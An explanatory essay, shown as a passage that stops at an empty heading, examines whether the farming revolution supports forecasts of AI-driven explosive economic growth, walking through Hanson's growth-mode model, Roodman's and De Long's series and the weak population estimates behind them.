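# The Farming Revolution as a Precedent in Forecasts of AI-Driven Growth

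## Growth rates, doubling times and the spread of farming

Some economists and AI researchers use the farming revolution as a precedent when they forecast long-run growth. They argue that the world economy began to grow many times faster when people turned from foraging to farming, and many times faster again with industry. A third jump of similar size is therefore possible, they argue, and artificial intelligence is its most likely cause. The best-known version of this argument comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he concluded that the world economy, which now doubles about every twenty years, might begin doubling in weeks within a century.

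Hanson put the case most plainly in *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum. Foragers doubled their numbers about every quarter of a million years. Doubling took about 900 years under farming, some 250 times faster, and about 15 years under industry, another 60 times faster. If the next change speeds up growth by a factor in the same range, Hanson wrote, the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, from 2025, draws a milder forecast from the same history. It describes the stone, farming and industrial ages and expects a fourth age of double-digit annual growth. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years.

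### Turning growth rates into doubling times

A quantity that grows at a steady annual rate r doubles in T years, where

T = ln 2 / r

and ln 2 is about 0.693. Growth of 0.04% a year (r = 0.0004) gives a doubling time of about 1,730 years. Growth of 0.076% gives about 910 years, close to Hanson's figure for farming, and 4.7% gives about 15 years, the figure for industry. The formula treats growth as continuous. With yearly compounding the answer differs a little at high rates (2.6 years against 2.3 at 30% growth) and hardly at all at prehistoric ones.

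Hanson compares eras by a speed-up factor, the doubling time of one era divided by that of the next. A drop from 910 years to 15 gives a factor of about 60. When growth is slow, an error of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the growth rate can double or halve this factor. The first two rates above, for example, differ by only 0.036 percentage points, yet one doubling time is nearly twice the other. Nobody can measure prehistoric growth directly with that precision.

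The starting doubling time also matters, and 15 years suits the fast growth of the later twentieth century better than the present. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). At those rates the economy would double in about 22 and 20 years respectively. Dividing 15 years by the quoted ratios of 250 and 60 gives about 22 days and three months, so Hanson's "week to a month" is shorter than the ratios imply. It fits better with a starting doubling time of about six years. In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial economy was still accelerating towards that pace.

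Hanson derives the foraging era's doubling time from two population figures, about 10,000 some two million years ago and about 4 million on the eve of farming. That is a 400-fold rise, or 8.6 doublings, which gives an average doubling time of roughly 230,000 years. This average describes the era well only if growth was fairly steady, as Hanson assumes, and there is some reason to doubt that. Foragers whom ethnographers have observed tend to increase at rates orders of magnitude above the archaeological estimates, according to *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* Modern medicine may explain part of the gap. But populations that repeatedly grew quickly for centuries and then crashed would also have an average growth rate close to zero.

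### World product and the Malthusian condition

For most of history, no one recorded world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The standard historical database, as Our World in Data (2025) presents it, has estimates for some countries as far back as year 1, but for whole regions only from 1820. For earlier dates, economists multiply population by an assumed income per person. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts world product in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times $400 each, a common figure for bare subsistence.

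What licenses this shortcut is the Malthusian condition, a state in which extra output leads to more people and not to lasting higher income per person. Economists usually write it as a small system of equations, which *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out. Leaving out random shocks, they are:

- wages: w = α − βp
- births: b = c₁ + γw
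- deaths: d = c₂ − δw

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, p the logarithm of population and α the level of technology. More people on the same land means a lower wage. A higher wage means more births and fewer deaths, and each year population changes by births minus deaths.

Suppose a better crop raises α. Wages rise, births exceed deaths, and population grows until the wage falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance. Setting b equal to d gives that wage as (c₂ − c₁)/(γ + δ). The expression does not contain α, so a better crop does not change the wage in the long run. Log population rises by the change in α divided by β. If β is 0.5, an improvement that initially raises wages by 10% eventually makes the population 21% larger.

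The same algebra distinguishes a level shift from a rate shift. A single improvement produces a level shift, in which population rises to the new maximum the economy can support and then stops growing. A rate shift is a lasting rise in the growth rate, which requires technology to keep improving faster than before. The two are easy to confuse in the case of farming because population would climb after its arrival either way, but only a rate shift would produce Hanson's new era of steady, faster growth.

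The assumption of flat income is hard to avoid over the very long run. The economist Benjamin Jones, drawing on earlier work by Lant Pritchett, points out that people cannot survive below a certain level of consumption, and that average income in the United States is now about 100 times that level. At the modern growth rate of 2% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years. Income cannot have grown at anything like that rate for much longer, or people a few centuries ago would have starved.

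Income per person could change more in the short run, and it did not always rise. DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course in economic history, that people who switched from foraging to growing cereals became shorter, sicker and more unequal. DeLong also compiled the world product series that Hanson used. If income per person fell when farming began, output grew less than population did. Whether or not it fell, "economic growth" in the farming era means growth in the number of people, and the evidence for it is demographic.

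### Exponential and superexponential growth

Exponential growth has a fixed percentage rate and so a fixed doubling time. In superexponential growth the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. A single formula covers both:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and the exponent B, called the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Growth is exponential when B is zero, because size then has no effect on the growth rate, and superexponential when B is above zero. The table shows two imaginary economies that both start at size 1 with a growth rate of 0.1% a year. In the second, B is 1, the simplest case of hyperbolic growth.

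| Size | Exponential (B = 0): growth rate | Year reached | Superexponential (B = 1): growth rate | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 693 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1,386 | 0.4% | 750 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 2,079 | 0.8% | 875 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 2,773 | 1.6% | 938 |
| 32 | 0.1% | 3,466 | 3.2% | 969 |

In the superexponential economy, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes 500 years and the fifth about 31. All the doubling times together add up to 1,000 years, so the formula gives an infinite economy at year 1,000. No real economy can follow such a curve to its end, though one might follow it for a long time.

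Hanson describes growth as exponential within each era, with the growth rate jumping between eras. Roodman fits one superexponential curve to the whole of the last 12,000 years. Over a long enough period the two accounts look much alike, because growth accelerates overall in both. They differ on the farming era, when the growth rate held roughly steady for thousands of years according to Hanson but tended to rise slowly throughout according to Roodman.

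### When and where farming began

People began farming independently in many places after the last ice age. *Let’s go fishing* counts at least eleven such regions, and *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance on agriculture* counts up to 19, with starting dates between 12,000 and 4,000 years ago. The oldest cereals with physical signs of domestication are 12,000 to 11,000 years old. Within a few thousand years of these beginnings, farming had become the main way humans fed themselves.

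Some transitions to farming were very slow. People in South Asia had domestic rice 9,000 years ago but came to depend fully on farming only after 4,000 years ago, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* dates maize to about 9,000 years ago in Mexico and 6,500 years ago in South America, which means it took some 2,500 years to spread from one to the other. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) compared the radiocarbon ages of 735 early farming sites in Europe and the Near East with their distances from 35 possible starting points. For some starting points the correlation was above 0.8, which is what a fairly regular advance would produce. Researchers still disagreed about how much of the spread came from farmers moving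 and how much from foragers copying their neighbours.

Even the line between forager and farmer is unclear. Many societies tended wild plants or mixed hunting with a little cultivation, and Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) object in *Unravelling domestication* that a two-way split leaves these societies out.

All this complicates any doubling time for "the farming era". World population at a given date combines regions that had farmed for millennia, regions just starting and regions where nobody farmed. Suppose each region had only a level shift, with its population rising to a new limit within some centuries and then levelling off. If these shifts were spread over several thousand years, the world total would still climb throughout and could look like steady exponential growth. Ruling this out requires evidence from particular regions, not just world figures.

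### Why AI forecasters look so far back

The modern record shows little sign of acceleration, so extending its trends to 2100 gives similar growth. In the United States, real income per person grew by 1.73% a year between 1790 and 2012, according to *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth*. The rate rose from 1.38% before 1900 to 2.17% after, but then levelled off, averaging 2.07% from 1940 to 1970 and 1.94% from 1970 to 2012. Growth in total output, which includes population growth, slowed from 4.14% a year before 1900 to 3.42% after.

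Over ten thousand years, growth has accelerated sharply in Roodman's data. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that the growth of world product in these data first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. A third tenfold rise would bring growth to 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", and on a simple extrapolation it would come within decades.

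Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. A colleague there had defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth in world product to 20 to 30% a year, and had given it a high probability by 2100. Davidson asked whether economic history gives strong grounds to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, which would make that estimate wrong. He concluded that it does not, though he gave the recent record more weight in forecasts of the near future because its data are better. Holden Karnofsky argues similarly in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that if growth has sped up before, whether in steps or along a curve, a forecast that it will do so again should not face an especially high burden of proof. This claim is much weaker than Hanson's, because it requires past growth to have changed a great deal but does not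 depend on the factor of 250.

The two records differ partly because they measure different things. The steady 2% is growth in income per person in a leading economy, while the long acceleration is in world product, which for most of the period tracked population. Population growth has since slowed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that world growth fell well below the long trend over the last half-century. It suggests that if growing populations caused the old acceleration, the slowdown can be expected to last unless machines can replace human labour.

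Farming is a precedent for the kind of growth Hanson forecasts only if three conditions hold. First, growth must have sped up when people began to farm and stayed faster, rather than rising only while farmers filled the land. Second, the speed-up must be part of a repeating pattern, so that its size helps predict the next one. Third, AI must share the cause of the speed-up. If growth sped up because of a warmer climate or new land to plough, that would give no reason to expect machines to speed it up again.

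## How prehistoric population and output are estimated

Nobody counted the world's population when farming began, so any claim that growth sped up at that time depends on estimates. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, describes three ways to make them: genetic evidence, archaeological remains (including summed radiocarbon dates), and educated guesswork. The first two can show rises and falls in particular regions, but Newberry found that neither was reliable or complete enough to give a world total. All six population datasets that Newberry compared rely on educated guesswork.

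The guesses used in the growth debate come from very few people. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey published a coarse population series in Scientific American going back to 1 million BCE. McEvedy and Jones (1978), in *Atlas of World Population History*, estimated the population of each country from 400 BCE onwards and of the whole world from 10,000 BCE. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined Deevey's early figures with those of McEvedy and Jones to test the theory that larger populations invent more. De Long (1998), in the few pages of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, then multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person to produce the first world product series covering a million years.

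Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its oldest figures. Roodman (*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, 2020) checked this whole chain of sources and built a new output series, but used the same population figures. For income, both De Long and Roodman relied on Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent decades estimating past output.

| Series | Population before 10,000 BCE | Population, 10,000 BCE to 1900 | Income per person |
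|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Deevey | McEvedy and Jones | None |
| De Long | Kremer | Kremer | Maddison from 1820; before that, inferred from population growth |
| Hanson | A genetic study and a 1984 estimate | De Long | De Long |
| Roodman | Deevey | McEvedy and Jones | Maddison from year 1; $400 in 10,000 BCE; interpolation in between |

### Population from 10,000 BCE to year 1

In all four series, the world population in 10,000 BCE is about 4 million. McEvedy and Jones derived that number from the population density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. Early humans ate meat as well as plants, and the same land supports far fewer meat-eaters because most of the energy in food is lost at each step up the food chain. They therefore assumed a human density ten times lower, one person per 10 square kilometres. They gave *Homo erectus* a range of 68 million square kilometres and assumed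 a quarter of it was habitable, for a population of 1.7 million. Later humans roughly doubled the territory by settling the far north, Australia and the Americas, and the climate improved as the ice age ended, so McEvedy and Jones somewhat more than doubled the population, to about 4 million.

They added that the population density of Aboriginal Australians supports their assumption. Newberry, however, cites the use of gorillas as an example of a highly questionable inference. Other population estimates for the same date range from 1 million to 10 million.

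The evidence is no better for the next 9,600 years. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, concluded that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to "ultimately derive from a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. That paragraph is probably one in the closing overview of McEvedy and Jones's atlas, where they describe sluggish population growth until 5000 BCE, a gain of nearly 50% over the next thousand years, and then roughly a doubling in each of the next three millennia. The doubling time falls to 500 years around 1000 BCE, and the population passes 100 million in 500 BCE. Kremer's table follows this closely, with 5, 7, 14, 27 and 50 million people at thousand-year intervals from 5000 BCE, and 100 million in 500 BCE.

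McEvedy and Jones put world population in year 1 at 170 million, lower than nearly everyone else. Five other estimates that they quote average nearly 300 million. They based their figure on a province-by-province study of the Roman world, but they also argued that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepts for human population. The argument from the curve is circular when economists use the same figure to find out which curve population followed, and an error in it can change which growth model fits best. McEvedy and Jones suspected that Deevey had got a figure for year 1 in the same way, by reading it off a graph.

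Other demographers also filled gaps with assumed growth. According to Newberry, a later reviewer gave most of Colin Clark's estimates the lowest grade because Clark had assumed a growth rate and had no data for the place and time. Jean-Noël Biraben drew a curve through published figures and, in Biraben's words, "extended it into the past".

Even so, the published series agree well. Roodman notes that they rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date. But their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. De Long wrote of the series available in 1998 that their closeness does not mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". The copying also weakens a check that Kremer ran. Kremer chose McEvedy and Jones's estimates because they were recent, numerous and regularly spaced, then found that population growth also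 rose with population in the data of Deevey, Clark and John Durand. That result would be persuasive if the four datasets were independent, but they draw on many of the same sources.

HYDE, a database of past populations that climate modellers use, gives error ranges of 1% either way for the year 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. A 75% range around 170 million runs from about 43 million to 298 million. The range for 10,000 BCE starts at zero, which is impossible, and HYDE gives no probability that the true figure falls inside any of its ranges. Its population figures are also not an independent check on McEvedy and Jones's atlas, because Newberry found the two sets essentially identical for most of the period.

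### How De Long turned population into output

The Maddison estimates of world income per person that De Long used began in 1820. To estimate earlier incomes, De Long plotted Maddison's figures against population growth from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long read this as the Malthusian link between income and population growth. If the same link held in earlier times, income can be estimated from population growth.

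De Long did not print the other half of the equation, the income at which population stops growing, but the published tables imply about $340. The estimate for 1 CE then works as follows:

1. Take population growth in the three intervals nearest the date, from 200 BCE to 200 CE. The rates are 0.063%, 0.045% and 0.057% a year, and their average is 0.055%.
2. Multiply by $1,165, which gives $64, and add $340. Income per person is $404.
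3. Multiply by 170 million people. World product is about $69 billion.
4. Adjust for new kinds of goods, which lowers income per person to $109 and world product to $18.5 billion.

The last step reflects De Long's view that ordinary statistics miss much of modern progress because they measure how much people can buy but not how many kinds of goods are available. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes to goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of available goods, so four times as many goods means four times the output at the same purchasing power. On this basis, De Long "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in income per person since 1800 by four. Because the series is in 1990 dollars, the correction lowers estimated incomes before 1800 instead of raising today's.

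This correction doesn't change growth rates before 1800, because it scales every earlier figure down equally, but it makes growth in the industrial era look much faster. Between 1800 and 2000, world product doubles every 34 years on average in De Long's uncorrected series and every 25 years in the corrected one. Hanson used the corrected series, which makes the jump from farming to industry look bigger. Roodman left the correction out, arguing that goods also became better and more varied before 1800 and that nobody can say by how much.

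De Long acknowledged how little evidence there is for early incomes. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint with added remarks, De Long wrote that economists without data can "make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth. The reasoning has some force. Well-fed settlers in the Americas roughly doubled their numbers every generation, or about 2.5% a year, while world population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Most people must therefore have been close to subsistence. Height data also support this conclusion, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches, against 69 inches both today and before farming.

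### What Roodman found wrong with the income estimates

Although people were poor, De Long's formula may not track changes in how poor they were. Roodman objects that it applies a relationship from the nineteenth century, when economies were escaping the Malthusian condition, to millennia when they were still in it.

Roodman also found problems in the calculation. Some of the data points behind the $1,165 are themselves imputed, including those for 1800, 1850 and 1875. De Long matched income in 1800 with population growth over the next fifty years, but income in 1960 with growth over the next five. The average of three intervals also gives each one equal weight regardless of length, so in the example for 1 CE, the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE count as much as the two centuries before them.

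Maddison later published estimates for earlier dates, which can be used to test De Long's method. They show world income per person falling slightly from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise over the first thousand years, from $404 to $494, and a small one to $512 by 1500. It shows a rise where Maddison shows a fall because population was growing faster around 1000 CE, at about 0.13% a year, and the formula assigns higher income to faster population growth. Maddison's early figures are also estimates, so the comparison cannot establish what incomes were, but it does not support the formula.

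These faults matter less for the farming era. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, income per person in De Long's uncorrected series stays between $331 and $530, while population rises more than a hundredfold. Up to year 1, world product in De Long's series doubles every 1,770 years on average, and population in Kremer's doubles every 1,850. The accuracy of the output series therefore depends mainly on the guesses about population.

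Roodman's replacement is simpler. It assumes income of $400 a person in 10,000 BCE, uses Maddison's figures from year 1, and fills in the years between known dates by making income rise and fall with population. This last assumption is a weakness. Survivors' incomes are thought to have risen after the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

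To allow for error, Roodman gave the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones. Roodman then lowered every output figure in line with HYDE's error ranges, and separately raised them all. The scale effect B moved only from 0.55 to 0.49 and 0.62, still well above zero. But lowering or raising every figure shifts all the ancient ones in the same direction. Growth rates would change more if, for example, the figure for 10,000 BCE were too high and the one for year 1 too low.

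### The figures for foragers

The size of the farming speed-up also depends on growth before farming. Hanson dismissed Deevey's numbers as "forty year old speculations" and replaced them with two others. The starting population of about 10,000 comes from a genetic study by John Hawks and colleagues. The second figure, a population of half a million that Hanson placed at 750,000 BCE, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss.

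Roodman doubts that either is an improvement. Genetic evidence of a bottleneck covers only the people living then who were ancestors of people today, and many others may have left no descendants. Weiss's figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. The paper assumes an inhabited area of 13.3 million square miles (34.5 million square kilometres) and a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people, not 0.5 million. When Roodman wrote to ask, Weiss readily assumed that the paper was mistaken. The error may be in the density rather than the total, since half a million people on that land would mean 0.014 per square kilometre, close to the 0.012 that Deevey used for 300,000 BCE.

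Hanson's picture of steady growth among foragers depends heavily on the population figure for 750,000 BCE. If that figure is half a million, population doubles about every 220,000 years before that date and every 250,000 years after it, which is close to a single exponential. If it is 9.65 million, population would have risen almost a thousandfold and then fallen by more than half before farming began. The average growth rate over the whole era is more reliable because it depends only on the first and last figures. Deevey's series gives a similar average, with population doubling about every 200,000 years between 1,000,000 and 10,000 BCE, but it also rests on guessed population densities.

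### How the start date changes the doubling time

The farming era's doubling time depends on the start date chosen, so it would have no single value even if every figure in Kremer's table were exact.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 4 to 170 | 0.037% | 1,850 years |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 5 to 170 | 0.071% | 980 years |
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.0045% | 15,500 years |

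Population grows 42.5-fold over the 10,000 years from 10,000 BCE, which is 5.4 doublings, and 34-fold over the 5,000 years from 5000 BCE, which is 5.1 doublings. The later start nearly halves the doubling time because it leaves out 5,000 years in which population rose by only a quarter. Population doubled every 230,000 years in the foraging era, so the speed-up factor is about 125 with the early start and 235 with the late one. Hanson's doubling time of about 900 years is close to the late-start figure.

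Either date is defensible. McEvedy and Jones argue that before 5000 BCE farmers cultivated too little land to affect the world total, so the later date better captures the growth of an economy that depended on farming. But people had begun farming thousands of years earlier, and the later date leaves out this slow beginning and measures farming only once it had succeeded. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.0031% a year between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE, before farming. This is two-thirds of the rate between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, so on these figures the large jump in growth came well after farming began.

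The late start also makes the result depend on the figure for 5000 BCE, the only date for which De Long found a serious disagreement. In 1986, Kenneth Blaxter estimated the population then at roughly 40 million, about eight times the usual figure. If his estimate is used and the rest of Kremer's table is unchanged, population doubles every 1,500 years before 5000 BCE and every 2,400 years after it, so growth slows just when Hanson's farming era begins.

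## Hanson's model of successive growth modes

Economists often describe single periods of history, such as the world economy since 1950 or the spread of foragers before farming, as exponential growth. Hanson therefore proposed to treat all of human history as a sequence of exponential periods, which leaves open how one period turns into the next. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study output instead of population over so long a span. His series has 54 data points, only two of them earlier than 10,000 BCE, and measures world product by the number of people it would support at subsistence.

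### Adding exponentials together

In the simpler form of the model, world product W is a sum of terms, each with its own fixed growth rate:

W(t) = A₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each A is the starting size of one part of the economy, and each T is its doubling time. Each part grows at a constant rate, so total growth accelerates only because the fastest-growing part starts tiny and makes up more and more of the whole.

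Suppose an old sector produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 1,000 years, while a new sector produces 1 unit a year and doubles every 100 years. After 500 years the new sector has grown 32-fold but is only 2% of the economy, and total growth has risen only from 0.07% to 0.08% a year. The new sector starts about ten doublings behind and gains 0.009 doublings a year, so it catches up after about 1,107 years. By year 1,500 it makes up 92% of the economy, which now grows at nearly the new sector's own rate of 0.69% a year. Total output therefore grows slowly for a long period, speeds up fairly quickly, and then grows fast for a long period.

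An economy of linked sectors can behave like this. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) describes the standard input-output model, in which every sector needs fixed amounts of the other sectors' goods as materials and equipment. If the sectors reinvest everything they make, next year's outputs equal this year's multiplied by a fixed matrix. Growth then settles at the rate of the fastest-growing mix of sectors, which depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Roodman points out that Hanson's sum could come from a linear system of this type. Hanson instead imagines an old and a new economy that exist side by side without affecting each other.

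### Sharp and gradual transitions

In a sum, the gap between the two growth rates fixes how quickly one sector takes over from the other. Hanson's second form, the CES combination, frees the speed of the transition from that gap:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the sizes of the old and new sectors, and a is the CES power. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two sectors' growth rates, and the weight on the new sector is y^a / (x^a + y^a). The power a therefore controls how strongly the larger sector dominates:

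- When a is 1, each sector's weight is its share of output, and C is the plain sum.
- When a is large, the bigger sector has almost all the weight. C is close to whichever of x and y is larger, and growth jumps when the new sector overtakes the old.
- When a is near 0, both weights stay near one half even if the sectors differ greatly in size, so growth changes very slowly.

Hanson describes the case a = 0 as the product of x and y, which grows at the sum of the two sectors' rates. But the formula is undefined at a = 0, and as a approaches zero, the growth rate of C approaches the average of the two rates. The table shows the growth of the imaginary economy above with three powers.

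| Year | Old sector | New sector | Growth, a = 2.4 | Growth, a = 1 | Growth, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| 500 | 1,414 | 32 | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,024 | 0.17% | 0.28% | 0.37% |
| 1,107 | 2,150 | 2,150 | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 1,500 | 2,828 | 32,768 | 0.69% | 0.64% | 0.42% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,048,576 | 0.69% | 0.69% | 0.47% |

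The power a also determines the combined value of the sectors. Two sectors of 100 units each combine to 200 if a is 1, 133 if a is 2.4, and about 159,000 if a is 0.094. Hanson therefore calls sectors substitutes when a is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

Hanson nests the formula to include more than two modes, first combining hunting with farming and then the result with industry. Each transition has its own power.

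### The fitted modes

The CES form gave these results in the version of May 2000.

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up factor | Doublings of world product | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

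The sum form needed four terms after the growth of brains.

| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up factor | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | more than 6.3 |

The first row of the CES table is based on the fossil record rather than economic data. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years. Hanson includes brain growth as a reference because an economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large brain, but he concedes that bigger brains are not obviously growth in world product. Without this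 row, the table contains two speed-ups.

The farming row is nearly the same in both tables. The farming economy grew hundreds of times faster than the foraging economy and far more slowly than the industrial one, so its growth rate stands out in the series whichever formula joins the periods. Errors in the population figures affect this row much more than the choice of formula does.

The estimate for industry depends heavily on the formula. Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret and concluded that it appeared only because the transition from farming to industry was slower in the data than a plain sum permits. Leaving it out made the fit visibly much worse. The CES form needs no such mode, because a power of 0.094 lengthens the transition. Measured from the point where industry has 10% of the weight in the growth rate to the point where it has 90%, the transition takes about 430 years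 with this power, compared with 40 in a plain sum. On the fitted CES curve, the doubling time of world product is about 96 years in 1750, 27 years in 1900 and 14 years in 2000. The economy would approach the 6.3-year doubling time in the table only after centuries.

Oddly, this means that industry does not overtake farming until 2020, although farming had become a small part of most rich economies long before then. Hanson accepts that much of the present non-farm economy must then belong to the "old" mode. Hanson suggests that the new mode might really be the growth of science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750.

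The two modes in the CES form are also not sectors whose measured outputs would add up to world product. With a power of 0.094, world product in 2020 is about 1,600 times as large as either mode.

Hanson revised the model several times. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette described an early version with only three exponentials in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000). The revision Hanson announced on a mailing list in April 2000 included the CES form. A later version keeps the four-term sum, the three CES modes and the interpretation of farming as a substitute for hunting. In its abstract, Hanson gives the next doubling time in days instead of the weeks used in the May abstract, and writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. The change of unit may not reflect a change in the fit, because the May estimates of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks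 equal 9 to 16 days.

The fitted doubling times seem to have changed very little. In a September 2001 mailing-list post, Hal Finney (2001) summarised the paper with doubling times of 224,000, 904 and 6.3 years. Only the farming figure, 904 years, differs from the May version, and the five-year difference may be a slip.

### Farming as a substitute for hunting

Hanson explains the farming power of 2.4 by competition for land and labour. Farming took up land where people could have hunted and time they could have spent gathering. As farming grew it displaced hunting, so the two together produced less than the sum of what each could have produced alone. Industry and farming, by contrast, helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often made farms more productive. This fits a power far below 1.

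Farming competed with foraging for labour. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, compared the calories that an hour of work brought in from wild foods and from the first farmers' cereals, and found no advantage for farming. This is consistent with Hanson's model, in which a new mode has to grow faster than the old one but need not yield more per hour. However, it means the model doesn't explain why people took up farming.

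Foraging survived in some places after farming spread. *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* describes foragers who kept their way of life and traded with neighbouring farmers. The farmers brought them new opportunities as well as competition for land.

However, the power measures only how abruptly the world total speeds up, and Hanson did not estimate it from evidence about land, labour or trade. With a power of 2.4, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, from roughly 6050 to 3650 BCE, compared with 5,800 years in a plain sum. The shift is this fast because the population figures behind De Long's series barely rise before 5000 BCE and climb much faster soon after. If those few guesses are wrong, the power could be quite different, even if farming and hunting competed exactly as Hanson says.

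A sharp world transition is also surprising because people began farming in different regions at different times, over some 8,000 years. Adding these local transitions together should produce a gradual change in the world total, even if competition for land made each one sharp.

### How well the model fits

Hanson chose the parameters that minimise the squared error in the logarithm of world product. The average error was 1.8% for the four-term sum, 1.7% for the CES form, and 10% for the best-fitting simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

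These are probably percentages of the logarithm of world product, because errors this small in world product itself would be hard to achieve with this series. For example, world population doubles between 1000 and 500 BCE in Kremer's table, but a curve with a 909-year doubling time rises by only 46% in 500 years, so it must miss at least one of the two figures by about 17%. If the percentages do refer to the logarithm, a 1.7% error at a world product of 50 million subsistence incomes is an error in world product by a factor of about 1.35.

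Hanson's two forms also have much more freedom to fit the data, with eight adjustable parameters each, compared with at most three for a simple hyperbola. Some of the improvement from 10% to under 2% would therefore appear even if growth had not come in separate modes.

According to Hanson, most of the remaining error in the sum form comes from fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years. If the curve is too high at one date, it is therefore likely to be too high at the next. Since one fluctuation can last longer than a doubling under farming, the 54 points provide far less evidence than 54 independent points would. In a forum discussion of long-run growth models, Roodman stresses that correlated errors can be a sign that a model has the wrong structure, and that the usual statistical tests assume independent errors. Roodman also counts Hanson's paper among the many in this literature that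 do not measure quality of fit systematically.

Hanson preferred the CES form, although its total squared error was only 8.5% lower than the sum's for the same number of parameters. The sum did better when Hanson refitted both forms using only the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, compared with forecasts of 35-fold from the sum and 22-fold from the CES form. The CES forecast was low mainly because it placed the transition to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. The CES estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, and Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

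Growth since 2000 does not support the CES form either. Finney noted in 2001 that the world economy was doubling about every 20 years and expected this to fall to the model's 6 years "over the next few decades". The fall is slower in the model, where the doubling time is still about 11 years in 2050. Even so, the model has growth rising to about 5.7% by 2026, while the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1%. De Long's correction for new kinds of goods, which is part of the series Hanson used, would add about 0.7 percentage points if such goods are still appearing at the same pace, but the gap would remain large.

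An error in industry's doubling time would change the estimated speed-up from farming to industry, which is about 140-fold if the doubling time is 6.3 years and about 60-fold if it is 15 years. It would therefore also change how closely that speed-up resembles the earlier one from hunting to farming. The farming row would stay the same.

### Why faster modes come late

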